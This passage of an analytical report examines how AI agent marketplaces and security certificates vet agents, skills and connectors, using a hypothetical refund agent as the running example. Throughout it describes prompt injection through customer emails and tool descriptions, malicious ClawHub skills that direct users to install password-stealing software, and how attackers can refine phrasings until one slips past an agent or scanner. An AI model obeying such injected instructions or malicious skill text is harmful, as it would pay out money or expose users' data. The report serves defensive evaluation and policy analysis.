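Who hosts the refund agent may matter more to the retailer than the listing. If the retailer runs it as a container, it can restrict the agent's access to AWS services and outgoing connections. CloudTrail can then record much of what the agent does in the account, but not why the model approved a refund or what the agent sent to an outside payment service. If the publisher hosts the agent, the retailer's emails leave its systems and the publisher has most of these controls.

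The *Document history* for AWS's seller guide lists a note added in October 2025 about confirming that agents use reasoning models and show autonomous capabilities. This protects customers from buying an old chatbot relabeled as an agent, but a more autonomous agent can also do more damage. In April 2026, nine months after the category opened, AWS added security policies for products that publishers host, covering data protection, vulnerability management and incident response.

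Google Cloud's integration guide for agents is mostly about selling them. The publisher connects its systems to Google's to learn of new orders, create customer accounts and link each account to a purchase. It must provide sign-up and login pages and, if it charges by usage, report that usage to Google. Letting customers log in with their Google accounts is optional. Following the guide makes an agent easier to buy and bill for, but it does not restrict what the agent may do with the retailer's data once the employee has logged in.

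| | Microsoft | Salesforce | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Checks the business and the applicant's employment | Requires membership of its partner programme | Runs know-your-customer checks on sellers | Links customer accounts to purchases |
| **Permissions** | Requires user approval, at least for calls that change data | Requires a classification of each custom action | Lets customers apply their own controls to containers | Outside the scope of the integration guide |
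| **Adversarial testing** | Scans agents in the Security Store; no injection test in the general agent rules | Has its security team attack the product for a limited time | Has a vulnerability management policy for hosted products | Outside the scope of the integration guide |
| **Logging** | Requires agents extended for Agent 365 to be visible there | Sets no log requirement in its review guide | Can record account activity around containers | Collects usage reports for billing |
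| **Updates** | Reviews each new package | Lets later versions inherit approval, within limits | Leaves container updates to the customer; publishers can change hosted agents themselves | Covers changes to subscriptions in the integration guide |

The table does not rank the four stores because its entries differ in kind. If a customer has the staff to set up its own controls over a container, those controls could protect it better than a review. The mid-sized retailer may not have that staff, and Salesforce's is the only one of these processes in which it can clearly count on an outside specialist having tried to break the product.

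### Testing behaviour that varies

Reviewers can check the fixed contents of an agent's package conclusively. Microsoft, for example, can find every hidden character in a manifest and would get the same result if it repeated the check. But an agent's decisions vary with the model, the wording of the request and the data in the account, so testers see only a sample of them.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out on 1% of emails that contain an injected instruction. A tester who tries 50 such emails has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures, since 0.99^50 ≈ 0.6. It takes about 300 emails to bring that chance down to 5%. If the agent fails only once in 1,000 times, a 300-email test will miss the problem about three times out of four.

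This calculation treats the tester's emails as a random sample of the malicious emails the agent will receive, which understates the risk. Fraudsters can buy the same product, try one phrasing after another and send the retailer only the one that works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them.

The tested agent also differs from the one the retailer will use. A test account might contain 20 tidy orders and one refund policy, while the retailer has years of orders, some entered by hand, and different policies for sale items and gifts. The retailer may also add a connector to its suppliers' mailbox, which gives strangers another way to send the agent text. If the publisher later switches to a new model, the earlier results lose much of their value. The new model may well resist injection better, but nobody can tell from the original review.

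More frequent testing would help. Microsoft already requires working test accounts and runs daily tests, so it could add emails with injected instructions and compare the results before and after each model change. The emails would have to vary, or a publisher could tune its agent to pass a familiar set. The tests would still cover only a sample of situations, so the retailer would also need a fixed payout limit.

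## Directories of connectors and skills for AI assistants

The retailer may not need to buy a complete refund agent. If its customer-service employees already use ChatGPT or Claude, an integrator could extend that assistant with a connector to the order system and a skill for handling refunds. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. OpenAI and Anthropic run directories of these extensions, and almost anyone can publish in other, open collections.

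### How a small extension gets broad access

An installed skill can have much the same access as an agent, though it looks more modest. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) explains that an agent compares a skill's description with the task at hand and, if the skill seems useful, loads its full instructions into the text the model is working from. Those instructions can direct the agent to read files, run commands or send messages, using whatever access the user has already granted. If a retailer's employee has connected the assistant to the company's mailbox and order system, a skill for polishing replies could use both.

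Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, attributes the danger of malicious skills to the lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority. A malicious skill doesn't have to break into a mailbox that the agent is already logged in to. Running the skill's scripts in an isolated environment helps only partly, because much of a skill consists of plain-language instructions, and the harmful step may be an ordinary email that the agent has permission to send.

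A remote connector runs on its developer's server, so it can't browse the employee's computer. But it receives whatever the assistant sends it, and the model reads its tool descriptions and responses. Both can contain injected instructions, as the descriptions in Microsoft's manifests can.

### Admission to the OpenAI and Anthropic directories

OpenAI invited outside developers to submit apps in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*) and now calls these apps plugins. A plugin can contain connectors, skills or both. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use the same plugin directory.

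OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every publisher to verify its identity as an individual or a business. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the publisher of a connector must also place a code from OpenAI on the connector's web domain to prove that it controls the domain. Anthropic accepts submissions from paying Claude customers and doesn't ask for this proof. It asks publishers whether the service behind the connector is their own, and under its criteria the connector's domain should match the service. A fraudster posing as the maker of the retailer's order system would need a lookalike domain to pass OpenAI's check, while in Anthropic's process a person or program would have to notice that the domain didn't match the service.

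OpenAI and Anthropic both require publishers to label each tool as either read-only or able to make changes. OpenAI adds a label for tools that deal with public or open-ended destinations, such as web search. Anthropic explains that Claude, like Copilot, can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for permission. To keep the labels meaningful, Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both read and write requests, even if its description explains which are safe. OpenAI similarly bans general-purpose tools that give access to operations its reviewers haven't seen separately. It also warns publishers that labels "do not grant permission", so an order system, for example, must still check whether an employee may issue a refund.

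Both also restrict what a description may contain. Anthropic rejects descriptions that interfere with other tools, contain encoded instructions, or direct Claude to fetch its instructions from elsewhere. These rules are broader than Microsoft's list of forbidden phrases because they cover an attack however it is worded, but applying them requires judgement in each case.

OpenAI bans plugins from collecting payment-card details, protected health information, government identifiers and passwords. Anthropic bans software from extracting Claude's memory, chat history or users' files, and from collecting conversation data beyond what its function needs, "even for logging purposes". This protects customers' privacy, but it could leave a publisher without a record of the conversation that led to a disputed refund. Like Microsoft's rules, these limits depend partly on trusting publishers to comply.

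The directories would probably reject the refund tool. Anthropic excludes software that transfers money or executes financial transactions for users, unless it has given written permission, and OpenAI prohibits services that execute money transfers. These bans keep a dangerous class of tools away from ordinary users, but a Claude user can still add any connector by its web address, and Anthropic doesn't review these custom connectors. The retailer could end up with a reviewed connector for reading orders and an unreviewed one for paying out money.

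#### Testing and updates

For a plugin with a connector, OpenAI requires a test account with sample data, a video walkthrough, five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. The publisher writes the cases. In OpenAI's example, a plugin for searching notes must decline to transfer $100, delete all the user's notes or open a workspace the user can't access. These are sensible tests of direct requests, but none covers a prompt injection hidden in a note. Plugins that contain only skills don't need test cases, although OpenAI scans the skills automatically.

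By default, Anthropic lists a connector with the label "Community" after an automatic scan. It may then select connectors that look highly useful and put them through a slower review, in which people test whether each tool works. Connectors that pass are labelled "Verified", which Anthropic says "isn't a security audit". Selecting for usefulness focuses reviewers' time on connectors that would benefit many people, but a little-used connector that can delete a company's records may never get a human review. Claude can suggest connectors of either kind during a chat, so even a Community listing can bring a publisher new users.

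The two companies differ most over updates. OpenAI scans each connector's server daily. If a changed tool description fails the checks, ChatGPT keeps using the approved one, and new tools stay unavailable until they pass. Publishers can appeal. Anthropic lets publishers change a connector's tools without resubmitting them. It does rescan each new version of a plugin, and keeps serving the old version if the new one fails. OpenAI's approach gives better protection against a harmful new description, but not against new code behind an unchanged description.

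### The official MCP registry

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched a preview of a public registry of connectors in September 2025. The registry stores a description of each connector and where to find or reach its software. It is meant mainly for other directories, which can copy the entries and add their own checks.

The registry lets a developer publish under a name only after they prove control of the matching GitHub account or web domain, a stricter rule than Anthropic's directory has. A retailer can therefore tell that an entry under a software company's domain came from whoever controls that domain. The check doesn't show whether the connector is safe, and an attacker can open a GitHub account in minutes.

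The maintainers of Model Context Protocol's connector directory leave security scanning to the services that host the software and to the directories that copy the entries. They remove malware, spam, illegal content and connectors that don't work, often after a report from the community, but they don't remove connectors because of security vulnerabilities. In their moderation policy, they advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". They normally mark a removed entry as deleted and leave its data accessible, so each directory that copied the entry has to act on the change.

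This division of labour keeps publishing easy, and a volunteer project could hardly inspect every connector anyway. But it protects the retailer only if a later directory checks the connector. An integrator who picks one straight from the registry has to check it themselves.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public skill collection for the open-source agent software OpenClaw. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all of its 2,857 skills at the time with help from an OpenClaw agent, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 skills were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The malicious skills posed as useful tools, many of them for cryptocurrency traders, and their documentation included instructions to install another program that stole passwords and other private data. By 16 February the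 collection had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

Other counts of malicious skills vary widely. Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes 76 that researchers confirmed by hand. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count, credits it to the security company Snyk, and puts the number of skills examined at 3,984. Koc and colleagues, from OpenClaw's foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, later published the verdicts of ClawHub's automated review as of 31 May.

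| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% | Researcher validated each finding |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% | Continued scanning |
| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 2% | Researchers confirmed each case by hand |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's automated verdict |

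Treating the fall from 12% to 0.3% as a before-and-after test would overstate the effect of ClawHub's screening, because the collection grew more than twentyfold between the two counts and the methods differed. The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, since the researchers didn't have time to examine every skill their scanner had flagged, though they counted copies of the same skill separately. The counts cover listings, so they don't show how many people installed the skills or lost anything.

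Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from several public sources and found that 81% of them, about 570, came from two accounts. A daily limit on how many skills a new account can publish would have slowed such a campaign considerably, with little inconvenience to a developer who has one skill to share. Attackers could get around the limit by opening more accounts, but identity checks would make that harder.

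### Screening after publication opened

OpenClaw announced a partnership in February with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. ClawHub sends VirusTotal each new skill as a package. If the service has no existing analysis of an identical package, a language model examines the instructions and scripts for signs such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, leaves suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. Skills are rescanned daily to detect any that have since become malicious.

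OpenClaw called the partnership "not a silver bullet". A skill can do harm through ordinary sentences that contain no virus. ClawHub has since added its own review system, ClawScan, which combines evidence from several scanners with the skill's declared permissions and the publisher's explanation. A language model produces nearly all the final verdicts. Anyone may still publish, and OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes user reports, holds, hidden listings and bans as safeguards for open publishing.

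### What an automated verdict is worth

In September 2026, the security company Tenable and OpenAI announced the AI Inspector, a similar form of automated review for Tenable's CyberAgents Exchange. It covers open-source agents, skills, MCP servers and "playbooks" that coordinate several agents. The summary of *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* (Beblow, 2026) promises a rigorous security review and "a clear signal" about which of them are safe to bring into a company. It gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. A security team would want both rates before relying on the signal, because tests of other scanners have found large errors of each kind.

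*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's skill scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills in a collection are malicious. At the same rates, the scanner would catch 91 of them and flag 5,445 harmless skills, so fewer than 2% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. Publishers would complain, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

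Detection rates also depend heavily on the choice of test samples. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 malicious skills of many types and ran each one in an isolated environment to confirm that it carried out its attack. They tested scanners on a broad set that included these skills and on a narrower set of real attacks collected from public sources. VirusTotal's detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between the two sets. It ranked first on the real attacks, most of which resembled one another, and near the bottom on the broad set. The best scanner designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks hidden in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions. A scanner that would have caught most of ClawHub's early malware might therefore miss later attacks.

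Combining scanners is an awkward remedy because they rarely flag the same skills. In the ClawHub data, Koc and colleagues found that all three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, while 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that five scanners agreed on only 33 of 27,111 skills in another collection. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove a large share of the collection, while blocking only those that all of them flag would remove almost nothing.

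Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each scanner examines. VirusTotal mainly recognises harmful files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that an automated system classified as malicious, and SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. That system had access to the scanners' results, so these percentages don't measure accuracy.

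ClawHub's system also rated 25,504 skills suspicious, 38% of the total. Many may be legitimate, because a useful skill can be inherently risky. A skill for issuing refunds should raise a warning about payments even if its publisher has done everything right. A list of what the skill can access and why would be more useful to the retailer than a label of "safe" or "suspicious", because the retailer could compare the list with the job it wants done.

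### Minimum duties for extension marketplaces

Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, puts less weight on finding every bad extension before publication. Writing in Tech Policy Press, he argues that a marketplace should be able to contain harm quickly and show what happened. From its own records, it should be able to establish what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. He proposes six duties:

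- verify each publisher with a signature and track versions of the extension;
- disclose its access in plain language and grant only necessary permissions by default;
- restrict risky actions by default, including rapid repetition;
- give users a readable activity history;
- maintain a switch that actually stops an extension from running;
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify affected users.

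Several of these would help the retailer. A limit on rapid repetition could stop the two $450 refunds that pass a rule checking each payment separately. The activity history would let the retailer work out which extension had issued them.

The duties would have only partly helped against the ClawHub campaign. Signatures would have made it easier to trace the skills to a few publishers, and victims notified quickly could have changed their passwords. But the program that stole those passwords came from outside ClawHub. Disabling the skill would not have removed the program once a user had installed it, and the marketplace would have had no record of what the program did. Containment works better against an extension that keeps doing harm, such as one that forwards invoices for weeks, which is close to Bouzoukas's example.

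The duties also assume that the marketplace has some control over execution. Anthropic has considerable control over the execution of remote connectors because their calls pass through its systems. It already counts calls and errors for each tool and shows the totals to the developer. It could presumably give each user a history of the calls made on their behalf, though the connector's developer would still know more about what changed in the connected service. ClawHub's skills run on users' machines, so ClawHub would have to collect activity records from those machines to answer the same four questions. Many OpenClaw users would reasonably resist that.

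A connector may keep some access even after it is successfully switched off. If its server holds its own token for the retailer's payment service, that token will remain valid after Claude stops sending requests to the server. The retailer or the payment service would have to revoke the token, so a notice of removal should list the affected tokens.

Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the typical time needed to disable an extension and to remove it "once deemed malicious". Both figures would be backed by records that outsiders can sample. The response time is measured from too late a point, because a marketplace could leave a complaint unread for three weeks, delete the extension within an hour of deciding it is malicious, and report a response time of one hour. Measuring from the first credible report would be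 fairer to users, even if some reports turn out to be wrong.

He suggests that governments enforce the duties through consumer protection and public purchasing contracts. He recognises that minimum standards can protect large incumbents, but thinks smaller marketplaces can meet these. That seems right for publisher checks, disclosures and removal times, but less convincing for activity histories and switches, which a marketplace can hardly provide for software it doesn't run. A law that imposed all six duties on every marketplace would favour companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that operate both the directory and the assistant. A narrower rule could make whoever runs the agent responsible for activity histories and switches, and leave open registries responsible for what they publish.

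## Security audits and independent certificates

Most listing reviews concentrate on the agent's package or its visible behaviour. An audit also covers the publisher's servers, staff accounts and procedures. These matter for the refund agent because the publisher's server may hold payment tokens for every retailer that bought the agent. Microsoft and Google have each set up an audit for products that connect to their customers' data. Accountants and private certifiers offer other audits that a publisher can use on any platform.

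### Microsoft 365 Certification

Microsoft describes its certification as an independent security and privacy audit of an app or agent and the systems that support it. Certification is voluntary for most publishers. An applicant must already have a verified account and an attestation no more than three months old.

The publisher first has 14 days to submit documents, including diagrams of its systems, an inventory of its software and a reason for each Microsoft permission the agent requests. An analyst uses these to decide what the audit will cover. It always covers backup systems and any connected system that an intruder could use to reach the agent's systems.

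The publisher then has 60 days, including time for corrections, to prove that it has the required security controls, such as multi-factor login for administrators. It uploads policies, screenshots and system reports, and the analyst may ask for an interview or a screen-sharing session. The analyst can grant up to 60 more days for a good reason, such as a delayed security test. After that, an unfinished application fails.

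Analysts check many of the technical controls on a sample of the publisher's servers and other components:

| Components covered by the audit | Components sampled |
|---|---:|
| Up to 5 | 1 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 |
| 11 to 30 | 3 |
| More than 30 | 4 |

A publisher with 3,000 servers starts with the same sample size as one with 31. If four of a publisher's 40 servers lack security updates, a random sample of four would miss all the faulty ones about 64% of the time. Analysts may catch such faults more often because they choose the sample to cover different operating systems, functions and locations, and can enlarge it if the servers they examine differ from one another.

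#### How the scoring works

Each control is worth between 1 and 3 points, depending on how risky Microsoft considers its absence. The controls fall into three domains: application security, operational security, and data handling and privacy. Each domain has its own pass mark, which Microsoft does not disclose.

In an invented example, a domain's controls are worth 20 points in total. A publisher that lacks two 3-point controls scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. It would pass if the secret pass mark were 65% and fail if the mark were 75%. Lacking six 1-point controls would give the same score.

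Keeping the marks secret makes it harder for publishers to work out which safeguards they can skip. It also means the retailer can't tell how many safeguards a certified agent may lack.

Some faults fail the application regardless of its score, including inadequate patching, missing multi-factor login for administrators and permissions that go beyond least privilege. Even if the publisher in the example had scored 95%, its application would fail if the agent requested permission to read every mailbox in the company when it needed only the customer-service one. Analysts manually compare the permissions the agent requests with the publisher's attestation, and ask for a business reason if they seem excessive.

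This check is valuable, but it covers only Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Outlook mail and other Microsoft 365 data. A different company issues the refund agent's payment token, so an agent with modest access to email could pass the check while holding a token that allows refunds of any size.

#### Penetration tests and the responsible-AI check

If an agent connects to services that Microsoft doesn't host or manage, the publisher must also hire an independent company to run a yearly penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the publisher's systems. The publisher has at most a month to fix critical and high-risk flaws, and the testers then have to confirm the fixes.

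For publishers that don't already commission such tests, Microsoft pays for up to 12 days of manual testing once the analyst has approved half of the controls. The publisher pays for any further days and owes 90% of the fee if it cancels in the final week.

Testers must check for the standard classes of web vulnerability, and faults that cause automatic failure include SQL injection and administrator accounts with guessable names. These are serious flaws in a server that holds payment tokens. But a publisher could meet the requirements without anyone testing how its agent responds to a deceptive email.

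The responsible-AI controls don't fill that gap. The analyst reads the publisher's answers alongside the agent's manifest to understand how the agent works with Copilot and what it does on the customer's behalf. Microsoft approves the controls if the answers match the agent's expected function and either Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard or guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. This review could reveal that a publisher had failed to mention that its agent issues refunds, but it wouldn't measure how often the agent issues them wrongly.

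#### Publication and renewal

Certified agents get a badge and a public page about their security and compliance. The publisher can also let customers' Microsoft 365 administrators see the evidence it submitted, and this option is on by default in the upload form. A retailer with a capable administrator could learn more from that evidence than from the badge, for example by reading how the publisher would respond to a security breach.

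The certificate lasts a year. The publisher can start renewing it 90 days before it expires, and must tell Microsoft about significant changes while it is valid. For agents hosted on Azure, Microsoft offers a preview tool that automatically collects some of the evidence and produces daily compliance reports. These can show that a server has lost its protection months before the next audit would, but they are unlikely to show that a new model is easier to fool than the one it replaced.

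### Google's assessment for sensitive account data

An app that wants to use a person's Google account must request scopes, which are named permissions such as reading email. Google classes the most sensitive scopes as restricted. Under Google's *Security Assessment*, an app that requests restricted scopes must pass a security assessment every year, based on the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) framework.

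Khalil (2025), in *Google CASA 2026*, explains that the rule applies when an app accesses restricted data from or through a server, and covers broad access to Gmail and Drive. If the publisher sold a version of the refund agent to retailers that use Gmail, it would probably need the assessment even if it sold the agent through its own website instead of a store, because Google controls access to the mailbox.

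The App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google founded, maintains the CASA requirements. It moved under the Linux Foundation in November 2023, and Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on its steering committee. The requirements cover authentication, session management, access control, encrypted communication, input handling and configuration.

CASA used to have three tiers. Khalil reports that assurance levels have replaced them, with the same requirements at every level but different ways of checking them:

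- **AL0**, roughly the old Tier 1, is a self-assessment and doesn't lead to certification.
- **AL1**, roughly Tier 2, has the developer run the tests and an authorised laboratory review the evidence.
- **AL2**, roughly Tier 3, has the laboratory test the running application itself.

Google assigns each app to AL1 or AL2 according to its number of users, the access it requests and other signs of risk. An app that reaches AL2 stays there in later years. The laboratory issues a Letter of Validation to apps that pass, and those that pass at AL2 also get a badge in the Google Workspace Marketplace. An app that fails may lose its access to Google's data.

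Khalil, whose company DeepStrike sells penetration tests, found list prices from about $675 to $5,400 in November 2026, depending on the level and the laboratory. One laboratory advertises that it completes AL1 in one to three weeks and AL2 in two to four weeks once it has everything it needs. Developers may need much longer to fix any problems found during testing.

Using access as the trigger has a clear advantage over a voluntary badge because a careless developer can't choose not to apply. It also directs attention to the apps that could expose the most data. But Google's trigger depends on access to Google accounts, not on everything an agent can do. A program that only sorts Gmail messages could face the same requirements as an agent that reads those messages and then pays out thousands of dollars.

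Those requirements derive from a standard for web applications. They include protection against harmful input such as SQL injection, but an app could pass the assessment and still let its model act on a false claim that a manager has approved a refund. The App Defense Alliance's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* describes the assessments as time-limited audits of interfaces that outsiders can reach, excluding cloud infrastructure and communication between internal servers.

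### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A publisher that sells to large companies often already has a SOC 2 report. Licensed accountants produce these reports under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. The examination considers an organisation's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

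In a Type I report, the accountant judges the design of the controls at one moment. In a Type II report, the accountant also judges whether the controls worked over a period of months. A Type II report might show, for example, that the refund agent's publisher removed the accounts of departing employees throughout the year. It also lists the cases where a control failed, so the retailer should read the report instead of relying on a logo on the publisher's website.

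In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new points for auditors to consider in SOC 2 examinations, including prompt manipulation, model monitoring and risks from automated decisions. It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier. An auditor could then ask what the publisher does about prompt injection. The examination would still concern the publisher's controls, so a publisher could follow a sensible procedure for testing its agent against injected emails and still end up with an agent that some of them deceive.

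ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. According to The Compliance Atlas' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), it appeared in December 2023 as the first management-system standard for AI, and the first certificates followed in 2024. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its work. Auditors assess the system in two stages, return for surveillance audits and later recertify it. They look for evidence such as AI impact assessments and model documentation.

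A certified integrator should therefore be able to name the person responsible for the refund agent and show how the firm assessed its risks. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits AI systems, thinks the standard does this well but says it doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba has a commercial reason to emphasise this gap, because it also sells audits under AIUC-1, a standard meant to close it. The distinction is still sound, because two agents from the same well-managed company can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to injected instructions.

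### AIUC-1, a certificate for one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. According to Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, people with experience at Anthropic founded the company, and it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six domains:

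- **Data and privacy** covers leaks, access to customer data and its unauthorised use for training.
- **Security** includes resistance to prompt injection and to attempts to bypass a model's rules.
- **Safety** deals with harmful outputs and calls for outside testing and human review.
- **Reliability** includes hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and unsafe use of tools.
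- **Accountability** requires records and clear disclosure. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists logs of an agent's actions and outputs, kept where permitted for investigations and audits.
- **Society** covers misuse for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm.

Before AIUC issues an AIUC-1 certificate, it tests the agent by trying to make it fail, and an accredited auditor reviews the company's policies and operational controls. BSI, a British standards and certification company, is one of the auditors and describes this review in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The process typically takes four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company with a certified customer-service agent. The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

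Quarterly tests suit agents much better than a yearly audit. If the refund agent's publisher replaced the model in February, the next quarterly test should cover the new model by May at the latest. The retailer could still be exposed for most of three months before that test, so a publisher that takes safety seriously would run the tests before releasing the new model.

#### The KPMG example

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained the certificate for the aIQ Capture platform in August 2026, after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for prompt injections, hallucinations and high-risk topics. KPMG's Tahirkheli said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, CFO Dive reported.

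This is more direct evidence about an agent's behaviour than a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. However, the 900 tests are spread across several different risks. Suppose 100 of them were prompt injections and none succeeded. An agent that falls for 3% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100, so the retailer couldn't confidently rule out a failure rate just below that. Tests of an agent that captures information are also weak evidence about one that issues refunds. The retailer would want to know how many tests were attempts to make its own agent misuse the payment tool, and what counted as a "major" failure.

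#### The link to insurance

AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents. When it launched publicly in July 2025, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". Car insurers had helped create crash-test standards, and he expected AI to need independent testers too.

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs received the first policy in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, with backing from traditional insurers. A refund that the agent pays because of an injected email may fall into neither category. The retailer would have to check a policy's wording and whether it compensates the customer or only protects the agent's publisher.

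Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a discussion featuring AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman, argues that a tester with insurance at stake has "skin in the game". An organisation that loses money when a certified agent fails has a reason to test it properly. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays and how much its insurers cover. AIUC also earns more as more companies get certified, and a lenient test would bring in customers long before any claims arrived.

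Like a crash test, AIUC-1 certification involves testing the actual product, which is better than reading the manufacturer's procedures. But the American insurers' crash-testing institute normally buys cars from dealers, as any driver would, whereas a company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate applies for it and presents its own agent. AIUC also helps write the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificate and arranges the insurance. Customers would have a better reason to trust the results if a second laboratory repeated some of the tests without warning.

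#### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced an assurance offering for AI systems and agents. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

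SOC 2 could give the retailer evidence that strangers can't easily get into the publisher's server, and AIUC-1 could give it evidence that they can't easily manipulate the agent through email. Calling the combination "comprehensive" still overstates what it covers, because the retailer makes some of the most important choices itself. For example, a well-tested agent from a secure company can lose a lot of money if the retailer gives it an unlimited payment token.

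AIUC-1 is spreading among auditors and software companies. On 4 November 2026, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become a fully accredited assessor. Two weeks later, the accounting-software company BlackLine said it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The AI coding companies Cursor and Lovable also hold it. These adoptions show that vendors expect customers to value the certificate, but they don't establish whether certified agents cause less harm.

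### Who pays, who tests and what customers see

| | Who pays | Who tests | What they examine | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft 365 Certification** | Publisher; Microsoft funds some penetration tests | Certification analysts and an outside testing firm | Publisher's systems, procedures and Microsoft permissions | Badge, public page and any evidence the publisher shares |
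| **CASA** | Developer | At AL1 the developer, with a laboratory reviewing the evidence; at AL2 the laboratory | Security of the web application | Marketplace badge at AL2 |
| **SOC 2** | Organisation under examination | Licensed accountants | Organisation's controls | Detailed report, usually on request |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Organisation seeking certification | Certification body | System for managing AI | Certificate and its stated scope |
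| **AIUC-1** | Company that offers the agent | AIUC for the agent; an accredited auditor for the controls | One agent and the procedures around it | Certificate and, if the company shares it, a report of about 100 pages |

In all five, the company being examined pays most or all of the cost, and in most it also chooses the auditor. An auditor that wants repeat business then has a reason to be quick and agreeable. Some accountants see this happening with SOC reports and warn, according to the Journal of Accountancy, that a push for high-volume services, sold as "fast and easy", may reduce quality and objectivity.

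TAC Security, an authorised CASA laboratory, advertises the "Fastest Turn Around Time with 100% Success Rate". A laboratory can achieve a perfect rate without lax testing by helping each developer fix faults until the app passes. But the rate gives developers a reason to choose that laboratory, and the retailer cannot use it to tell an app that passed at once from one that barely passed on the fifth attempt.

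Google could easily reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the laboratory itself, since it already decides which assurance level an app needs. The developer would still pay, but laboratories would compete for Google's approval instead of the developer's. The App Defense Alliance could also publish how often apps fail their first assessment at each laboratory, although these rates would need some adjustment for the kinds of app each laboratory receives.

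### Which platforms accept or require each certificate

Google's rule is the clearest of these requirements because an app can't keep restricted access to Google accounts without a current assessment. Khalil notes that Amazon runs a similar yearly assessment cycle for apps that handle buyers' personal data through its interface for marketplace sellers. If the retailer also sold on Amazon, a refund agent with access to those orders might have to meet that requirement too.

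Microsoft recommends its certification for apps that use Microsoft Graph or have high governance needs, and in some cases requires it before an app can run in Microsoft's own corporate environment. Microsoft therefore sometimes requires more evidence from apps that handle its own data than from apps that handle the retailer's. Any large customer may set stricter rules for itself, but this requirement suggests Microsoft considers the certificate informative. A retailer could adopt the same rule by allowing employees to install only certified agents.

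SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an older information security standard, can shorten both audits. Microsoft's analysts accept them, along with two other frameworks, as evidence for some controls. The earlier audit must have covered the same systems and tested the same control, and a SOC 2 Type II report must be no more than 15 months old. The scope condition matters because a company can commission a report on one product and advertise it alongside another. Google's CASA accelerator similarly matches existing certificates to CASA requirements so that developers don't have to repeat checks.

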